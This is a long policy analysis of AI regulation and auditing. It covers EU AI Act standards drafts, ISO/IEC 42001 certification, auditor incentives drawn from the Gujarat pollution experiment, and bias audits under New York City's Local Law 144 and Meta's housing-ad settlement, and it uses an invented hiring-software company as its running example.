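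Consulting the people affected would make Alder's choice harder to defend. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard describes it as "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a recruitment system. But that wording appears only in an example attached to a clause under which the provider "should consider" consultation, so Alder can consider it and decide against it.

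### How far the control hierarchy limits a cheap fix

One part of the risk management draft does conflict with Alder's approach. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German technology association that also sells consulting on the subject, describes the draft's three levels of control. The provider should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training for users only as a last resort. Alder therefore can't substitute a warning in the instructions for a feasible design change.

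The Act already contains most of this order, although VDE presents it as something that standards add. Article 9(5) calls for providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then to control the risks they cannot eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Commission's original proposal was stricter and required reduction "as far as possible".

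The hierarchy still leaves three gaps. First, it ranks measures by kind, not by how much harm they prevent. Moving the cut-off, as Alder did, is a design change just as retraining the model is, but it takes an afternoon and does nothing about employment gaps. Second, the order has less force when a provider has already graded a risk as acceptable. In VDE's account, the provider must reduce only the unacceptable risks before sale, so a lenient criterion at the start can save it from having to look for a better design. The wording of Article 9(5) is broader, covering the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, but an authority would have to argue that this includes risks graded as acceptable. Third, "technically feasible" does not specify how much money a company has to spend.

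*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to fill this last gap with the principle from safety regulation that providers should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than the added safety is worth. Alder would have to explain why it had not removed the employment dates, and saying that its tool already met its criterion would no longer be a full answer. However, the principle lets providers consider cost, which a strict reading of "technically feasible" does not.

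### Choosing which errors count

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Both the metric and the sample affect which version of a product looks best.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The table compares one model, at a strict and a lenient cut-off, with a program that rejects everyone. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Recall is the share of suitable applicants who make the shortlist.

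| | Suitable, shortlisted | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, shortlisted | Unsuitable, rejected | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 60 | 40 | 30 | 870 | 93% | 60% |
| Lenient cut-off | 90 | 10 | 110 | 790 | 88% | 90% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0% |

If the provider sets a pass mark of 90% accuracy, the strict version and the program that rejects everyone both pass, but the lenient version fails. If it sets a pass mark of 85% recall, only the lenient version passes. Most applicants are unsuitable, so rejection is usually correct, and an accuracy mark gives the provider a reason to reject more people. A recall mark instead gives it a reason to lower the cut-off or get better training data on suitable people with unusual careers.

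Which version is better depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a suitable person is *w* times as bad as wasting a recruiter's time on an unsuitable one. The total cost of errors is 40*w* + 30 for the strict version and 10*w* + 110 for the lenient one. The lenient version is better when

40*w* + 30 > 10*w* + 110, or *w* > 2.67.

An employer with too many applications might set *w* at 1, while an applicant would set it much higher. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, but in practice the provider does by choosing a metric.

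Changing the sample can reverse a result even when the metric stays the same. If the provider tests on a balanced set, half suitable and half unsuitable, and each version makes each kind of error at the same rate as before, the strict version now scores 78% for accuracy and the lenient version 89%. Customers therefore learn very little from a reported accuracy figure unless the provider also says who was in the sample.

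The duty to declare the metric helps buyers who understand these differences. An employer could refuse a tool whose instructions give accuracy but not recall. But the applicants the tool wrongly rejects have no part in that purchase.

### Choosing what the system must withstand

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or something goes wrong. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how providers could assess it under the AI Act, argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the model, and the paper finds that the planned general standards don't yet give providers enough detail to choose them.

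Many of the available methods come from the international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. The series distinguishes statistical methods, which measure performance on a sample of disturbed inputs, empirical methods, which rely on trials and observation, and formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. The tester defines that region, and the proof does not cover inputs outside it.

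A simple scoring rule, far simpler than a neural network, shows the effect. Suppose a tool scores applicants by

*s* = 0.7*e* + 0.3*k*

where *e* is experience and *k* is skills, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and it shortlists anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.54. The tester wants to know whether a small error in reading her CV could cost her the place, and allows each input to be wrong by up to ε, the perturbation radius. In the worst case both inputs are too low by ε, and the score falls by 0.7ε + 0.3ε = ε. With a radius of 0.03 she stays on the shortlist whatever the errors. With a radius of 0.05 she can lose her place.

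Even with a fixed radius, the tester can choose how to measure the errors. The tester could limit the combined size of the two errors, measured as a straight-line distance, so that they cannot both reach the maximum. The largest fall is then ε × √(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.76ε. At a radius of 0.05 that is 0.038, less than the applicant's margin of 0.04, so the decision counts as robust again even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

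Suppose that 4% of all applicants score within 0.03 of the cut-off and 12% within 0.05. Under the first way of measuring, 96% of decisions are stable at the smaller radius and 88% at the larger one. A provider with a pass mark of 90% needs no fix if it picks 0.03, but at 0.05 it has to change the model or send borderline cases to a person. A test of the model alone would not count that human review. Stability also has to be measured alongside accuracy, because a program that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable.

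Other disturbances may matter more than small numerical errors. A CV can have two columns that the software reads in the wrong order, a foreign job title it doesn't recognise, or keywords hidden in white text. A provider that trains its model to tolerate numerical noise can improve the proven score without helping with any of these. Testing on a few hundred messy CVs from real applicants may cover more of the disturbances that matter than the proof does.

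The cybersecurity draft is more specific about the kinds of test. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on resistance to data poisoning (tampering with training data), adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause a model to make errors), attempts to extract confidential information, and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. Naming the attacks makes it harder for a provider to ignore one altogether.

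The results will still depend on the provider's assumptions. One clause covers how much the attacker knows. If the attacker can see only the system's answers, limiting the number of queries may be enough to pass. If the attacker has a copy of the model, query limits are useless and the provider has to make the model itself harder to fool. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in its technical documentation. This exception is sensible because some defences don't exist yet, but a company could also use it to avoid a defence it finds too expensive.

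### The dispute over process requirements

One argument for regulating the process is that no single error rate would suit hiring software, exam marking and medical devices alike. Another is that any number would go out of date. The risk management draft leaves it to other standards or regulations to supply specific methods for particular systems.

There is also a democratic argument that a committee of technical experts has no mandate to decide how many qualified people a hiring tool may wrongly reject, because that is a political question. But this argument better supports letting a legislature or regulator decide than leaving the choice to the company that sells the tool.

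The approach also has a respectable precedent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard that medical device manufacturers have used for many years. The sentence about acceptable risk levels closely follows one in that standard. But the European drafts adopt its flexibility without all of the checks that apply to medical devices. A notified body reviews the riskier kinds of device before sale, and many devices have their own standards with specific tests. A provider of hiring software has neither an outside reviewer nor, so far, a specific standard to follow.

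Critics object that such requirements are hard to verify and invite minimal compliance. An authority can check that Alder wrote down a criterion, tested against it and kept the report, but the standard gives it no figure to show that the criterion was too weak. If the Commission cites the standard, the authority will also have to start from the presumption that Alder meets the requirements the standard covers. It is unclear how far that would protect a lenient threshold, because a standard that specifies no acceptable level arguably doesn't cover the level at all. The Act also lets authorities intervene against a compliant system that still presents a risk. Whether it challenges the threshold or uses this power, the authority has to do the work after the product is on sale.

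The European Commission's own review criteria give the critics some of their strongest support. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would judge the AI standards against an existing checklist. Under that checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The risk management draft seems unlikely to meet every item, because it lets the provider choose the acceptance criteria and has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence.

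The checklist may be too rigid for this law, since Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, which is a requirement on the company. The Commission is willing to reject texts it finds unsuitable, and it ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17. In February 2025 it reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The May 2026 draft still has no risk levels, so the committee evidently left them out on purpose.

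A compromise would keep the general process and add specific tests for each use. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes this for robustness, with general standards setting principles and terms, and standards for particular fields identifying the risks and suitable methods. For hiring tools, such a standard could require Birch's paired test and let each provider set its own threshold. Alder would then at least have to measure the hazard it had identified, and a buyer could compare its result with Birch's. If the delays continue, the Commission could fill part of the gap with guidance. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming Commission guidelines that touch on risk management and quality management.

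### Who writes the standards

Because the drafts leave so much to providers, it matters how many of the drafters work for providers, but the public can't find out. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the committee's code of conduct, members who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

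The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also noted that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the risk and quality management standards. The Commission argued that industry needs to take part because the work is technical and companies are the main users.

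A head count is a poor measure of influence, because someone whose employer pays for two days a week of drafting can propose far more text than a volunteer who attends the occasional meeting. The EU tries to offset this by giving the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, for standards work in all fields, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Its own seven representatives attend as observers and don't draft.

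The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, her office announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission had held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Once it is cited, the public has a right to see the text under a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission does not extend that right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and says disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On that view, a rejected job applicant could eventually read that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, but could not see the records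 of who argued for leaving such a level out.

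## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation instead of the model

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a whole organisation, whereas the European drafts concern particular high-risk systems. A company that builds, sells or uses AI writes its own rules for managing it, and an outside auditor checks that the rules cover certain topics and that staff follow them. The company can earn a certificate without the auditor running its model.

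The Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty, which EN 18286 covers instead. CEN still adopted it without changes in March 2026 (European edition of ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023). The "EN" prefix brings no presumption of conformity, so the standard's influence still depends on customers and governments that ask for the certificate.

### What a company has to do

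The Bureau of Indian Standards published the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard starts with senior managers, who adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for carrying it out and provide the resources. The company then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assesses each risk by its consequences and likelihood.

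Risk has a wider meaning here than in the European drafts. It is the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, and the company looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. For Alder, the invented company whose hiring tool marks people down for gaps in employment, losing a large customer could count as a risk just as much as rejecting a parent who took leave. A separate impact assessment partly corrects for this. Alder has to assess how the tool's use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It has to take the results into account in its risk assessment but does not have to publish them.

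Alder next chooses its controls, the standard's word for measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine headings, and 25 call for the company to document something. Alder might record where its training data came from, write down how it will verify the tool, keep logs while the tool is in use and give outsiders a way to report harm.

None of the 38 controls is compulsory for every company. Alder lists the ones it needs in a statement of applicability, where it must justify what it includes and leaves out. It can leave out a control if its own risk assessment found no need for it, so a lenient assessment also shortens the list of safeguards. A designated manager then approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

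Once the tool is in use, Alder monitors it with measures and methods it chooses itself. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether practice matches both the standard and Alder's own rules, and senior managers review the findings. If something goes wrong, the company must look for the cause, check for similar problems elsewhere and confirm that its fix worked.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance level for a model, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum refusal rate, and contains no test questions. The closest control requires the company to define its own verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them. A company can therefore carry out every step and still have a dangerous product. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

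### A certification audit from application to renewal

Certifiers follow a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). It adds rules for AI to the general ones for auditing management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, which approves certifiers, sets out both sets of rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Europe may adopt ISO/IEC 42006 too, since CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for comment until 10 October.

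The company applies to a certifier and proposes a scope, meaning the activities and systems the certificate will cover. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. But a company with two products can choose to seek a certificate for just one.

The certifier then works out how long the audit should take. The final draft of the auditing standard bases this partly on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Staff numbers are a rough guide, because a small team can release a model that millions of people use. The certifier also has to consider how complex the company is and how risky its products are.

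In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly by reading documents such as the policy and the risk assessment. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a guide for clients from the certifier LRQA, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. Before the audit, the company has to declare anything it will not show, which might include source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

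Stage 2 checks whether the system works in practice and whether the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of the records. The company knows the dates in advance and may object to individual auditors. The auditors have to explain at the closing meeting that they saw only a sample.

The certifier has to verify that any major failure to meet the standard has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but for a minor failure it needs only an acceptable plan for correction. If it cannot verify the correction of a major failure after six months, it has to repeat stage 2. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

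The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a renewal audit in the third. The surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit, or two to five days or more, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to have at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of audit training. A team leader needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits or, during a transition period of about two years, three information-security audits. People with this background should be good at finding a missing approval or an untrained employee. But one year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging whether a lab's test for dangerous capabilities measures the right thing, though the certifier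 can bring in technical experts.

### What the auditor can see

The audit favours mitigations that leave records. The table gives some examples.

| Mitigation | What an auditor can check | What the audit may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A manager responsible for AI risk | The appointment, the manager's knowledge, past decisions | Whether the manager could stop a profitable launch |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | The test plan, the results, the approval | Whether the model refuses requests outside the test |
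| A channel for reporting harm | A sample of reports and the company's response | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
| Removing employment dates from a hiring model | The record of the change, test results before and after | Whether the model infers the gap from other data |

The auditors have to determine whether the company chose the necessary controls and achieved its objectives. As a team, they must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to a weakness in the management system. An auditor who read complaints from rejected parents could ask Alder why it had graded the harm as minor. But if no complaints had arrived, the auditor would find only a passing result in the file. Birch's paired test would expose the problem, but neither standard requires the auditor to run it.

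Examining a single product closely can turn up much more. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a program that recognises emotions from faces and controls an interactive film. They used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers the system's own properties. The first model lacked the race and age data needed to evaluate its fairness, so they changed the datasets. Technical testing then revealed further shortcomings, including inconsistent performance, and the improved model was more accurate. Autischer and colleagues were certifying their own system and covered only two of the questionnaire's six areas, so the pass means little. Their changes to the model are better evidence that testing a product can lead to fixes in it.

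A buyer could ask for both kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC allows a certifier to use the management certificate as one part of a separate product certification scheme.

### What AI companies say about their certificates

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier labs to have one. Schellman, an accredited American company, issued the certificate. ISO/IEC published its final rules for certifiers six months later, so that first audit could not have followed them.

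Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as "independent validation" that the company has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is close to what an audit can show. It also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of the framework. An auditor can confirm that such testing takes place, but the standard does not specify how rigorous it should be. The announcement gives the certificate's scope only as Anthropic's "AI management system" and does not name any models.

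Anthropic has also linked the certificate to voluntary promises it made to governments, including the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and the safety commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Customers can easily find the certification through the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025).

Other companies have defined the scope by product. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate that covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A certificate for such a service covers how Amazon manages it, not how each developer trained its model.

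The certifiers' rules require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a lab may not present its model as "ISO 42001 certified". A customer who sees the certificate on a sales page may still conclude that the model is certified.

### Evidence from older management standards

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cause less harm than those without one. The best available evidence comes from studies of ISO 14001, for environmental management, and ISO 9001, for quality management. The current editions of both standards share much of their structure with ISO/IEC 42001, but the studies were of earlier editions.

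In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. They reported that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. The "weak sword" of the title is an outside audit with no duty to publish the result, and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same arrangement.

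Better-run facilities may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to cut pollution. Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and statistically modelled the decision to seek a certificate, but such a model can't rule out every hidden difference between certified and uncertified facilities. The emissions figures also came from the facilities' own reports to the government.

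Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of their conformity to the standard was ceremonial, with daily work changing less than the documents suggested. Nine cases cannot show how common this is. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) compared certified facilities and found that thorough implementers of ISO 14001 had better environmental performance than superficial ones. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer could not have told them apart by asking for it.

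David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) matched ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. It found that adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and that the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a slight fall is somewhat encouraging. The larger gains were in business performance, which is closer to the standard's purpose.

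These studies suggest that management standards are more than paperwork. Writing procedures down can help a company notice problems, in which case, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Companies benefit on average, but the benefit varies widely between them, and an auditor who passes both thorough and superficial systems gives companies little reason to choose a thorough one.

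### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor may also see a problem and not report it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

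The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
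- Independent technical staff returned to some plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine solid pollution in smoke). Independent measurements put the true figure at about 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they had picked numbers that would pass.

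Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants in turn cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest average effect relative to how widely the plants' readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment did not change the pollution limits or give the plants any new equipment.

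Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the comparisons of certified and uncertified companies, because the two groups of plants should have been alike at the start. Its main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so the results cannot show how much central payment would have achieved without the back-checks.

### Why payment is part of the test

A test protocol specifies who does the testing, and the Gujarat case shows why it should also specify who hires and pays the testers. Both groups of plants faced the same pollution limits, but under the old system plants could pass cheaply by hiring an auditor who would write down an acceptable number. A plant that could do this had less reason to buy a filter.

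The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that failing a client costs a certifier *F* in future fees with probability *p*, while wrongly passing one costs it *L* with probability *q*, perhaps because it loses its accreditation. A certifier that cared only about money would gain from a false pass when

*pF* > *qL*

With invented figures of $60,000 for *F*, 30% for *p*, $500,000 for *L* and 1% for *q*, honesty costs the certifier an expected $18,000 and a false pass only $5,000. Back-checks that raised *q* to 4% would raise the expected cost of a false pass to $20,000, making honesty the less expensive choice. Random assignment and central payment instead reduce the expected cost of honesty by bringing *p* close to zero. Real certifiers also care about their reputation and professional standards, so they may well be honest even when the formula favours a false pass.

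The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers address part of the problem. A certifier may not sell its clients consulting on AI or risk management, carry out their internal audits or recommend specific solutions. It also has to show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. But clients still choose the certifier and pay its fees. The certifier has to observe its own auditors from time to time, but neither set of rules requires an outsider to repeat a sample of the audits.

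The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to AI management audits. A back-check of a chimney produces a number that can be compared with the auditor's number and a legal limit. Two honest auditors could read Alder's risk assessment and disagree about whether it was adequate, and nobody could settle the disagreement by taking another measurement. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator with the power to punish plants, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier reports to the company and normally has to keep the report confidential. Central payment would remove a reason to be lenient, but back-checks would work much better if the standard also required tests of the model that others could repeat.

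## Bias audits and the four-fifths ratio

A bias audit produces a number that a second auditor could check, but an audit of a management system rarely does. In American hiring, the usual number is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who are selected) divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method works against a group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calling it "merely a rule of thumb". But an employer with a ratio of 0.79 may have to defend its hiring in court, so companies that sell hiring software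 have good reason to aim for 0.8. (The threat from federal agencies has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone. Applicants can still sue.)

### Two ways to reach 0.8

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it well. A hiring tool shortlists 50 men, of whom 40 are suitable, and 30 women, of whom 20 are suitable. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. To reach 0.80, the vendor has to get ten more women onto the shortlist.

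The lab could find out why the hiring tool misjudges women, perhaps because few women appeared in the training data, and retrain it on better data. Or it could drop a feature on which women score lower, without checking whether that feature helped predict who could do the job. For simplicity, we assume that neither fix changes the men's results.

| | Women shortlisted | Suitable women shortlisted | Suitable women rejected | Impact ratio |
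|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Retrained on better data | 40 | 34 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Feature dropped | 40 | 24 | 26 | 0.80 |

Dropping the feature adds ten women to the shortlist, but only four of them are suitable. The vendor would have done about as well by picking ten at random from the women it had rejected. Dropping a feature is sometimes the right fix, as when Birch removed employment dates from its model, but the impact ratio doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The vendor could also raise the ratio to 0.81 by cutting the number of men on the shortlist to 37, which wouldn't help any women.

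The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, so a vendor can't add points to women's scores. Dropping features is easier to defend. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas and colleagues examined what 18 vendors of hiring assessments had disclosed about their methods. They found that some used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies wrote for paper tests, as a design target for software. These vendors tested each new model against the rule, removed features that contributed to a low ratio, and retrained the model.

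### New York City's test

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, made the impact ratio part of a compulsory test. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

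Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The rule's example, with 2,571 applicants, shows why the combined categories matter. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.789, the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

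An auditor could leave that ratio out, because the rule lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and 17 applicants are less than 1% of 2,571. The exclusion has a sound statistical reason, since one decision can greatly change the ratio for such a small group. The summary must still give the group's numbers and the auditor's justification, but a reader who looks only at the ratios would see none below 0.8.

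Pooling data from several employers can hide a large disparity at one of them. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool if that employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. Another shortlists 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women. Together they have shortlisted 50% of the men and 46% of the women, so both can publish a ratio of 0.92. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employers need not have been filling the same kind of job.

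For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But few employers interview half of their applicants, and one that interviews only the top 20 might select 15 men and five women, a ratio of 0.33.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers also have considerable control over whether the law covers them. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software 40% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 60% needs no audit, but it would need one if it reversed those weights.

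The audit also doesn't test validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would produce ratios close to 1 in any large group. Employers with too little data from actual use may rely on test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios contained no information about the tool.

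### What employers published

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early search for the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as if applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and follow-up checks turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

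These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or shop work.

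Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have performed that well, but employers may also have withheld poor results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. A company's lawyer might well advise withholding such a report, because the city's fine for not publishing could cost less than a discrimination suit based on the published numbers.

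Gerchick and colleagues found less favorable results in a larger collection of audits. Of the 116 they gathered, published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because a report can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Even the good ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives a ratio of 0.90. If another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 45/130 and the ratio to 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under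 the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

The clearest documented responses to Local Law 144 are decisions about what to publish and where to use a tool. It is unknown whether any vendor made its software fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 reports, but the audits rarely identified the tool's version, so a change in the ratio could have come from new software or new data.

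### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

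DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.) But the department declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone whether it counted enough in the decision to be covered by the law, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that has published nothing still has little reason to expect a fine.

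### Meta's housing ads

Meta faced a much stricter test. In June 2022 it settled a federal lawsuit alleging that its algorithms discriminated in deciding which users saw housing ads. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* describes the main remedy, a new Variance Reduction System. The two sides agreed on numerical targets for it in January 2023.

The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group *g*, let *e* be the group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to the eligible audience, and *d* its share of the showings of this particular ad. Then

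variance = ½ × Σ |*e* − *d*|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible showings, but an ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system takes this measurement repeatedly while the ad runs. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the audience back towards the eligible mix. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

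The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

| Group and variance limit | Target, ads shown at least 300 times | Result | Target, ads shown over 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
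| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

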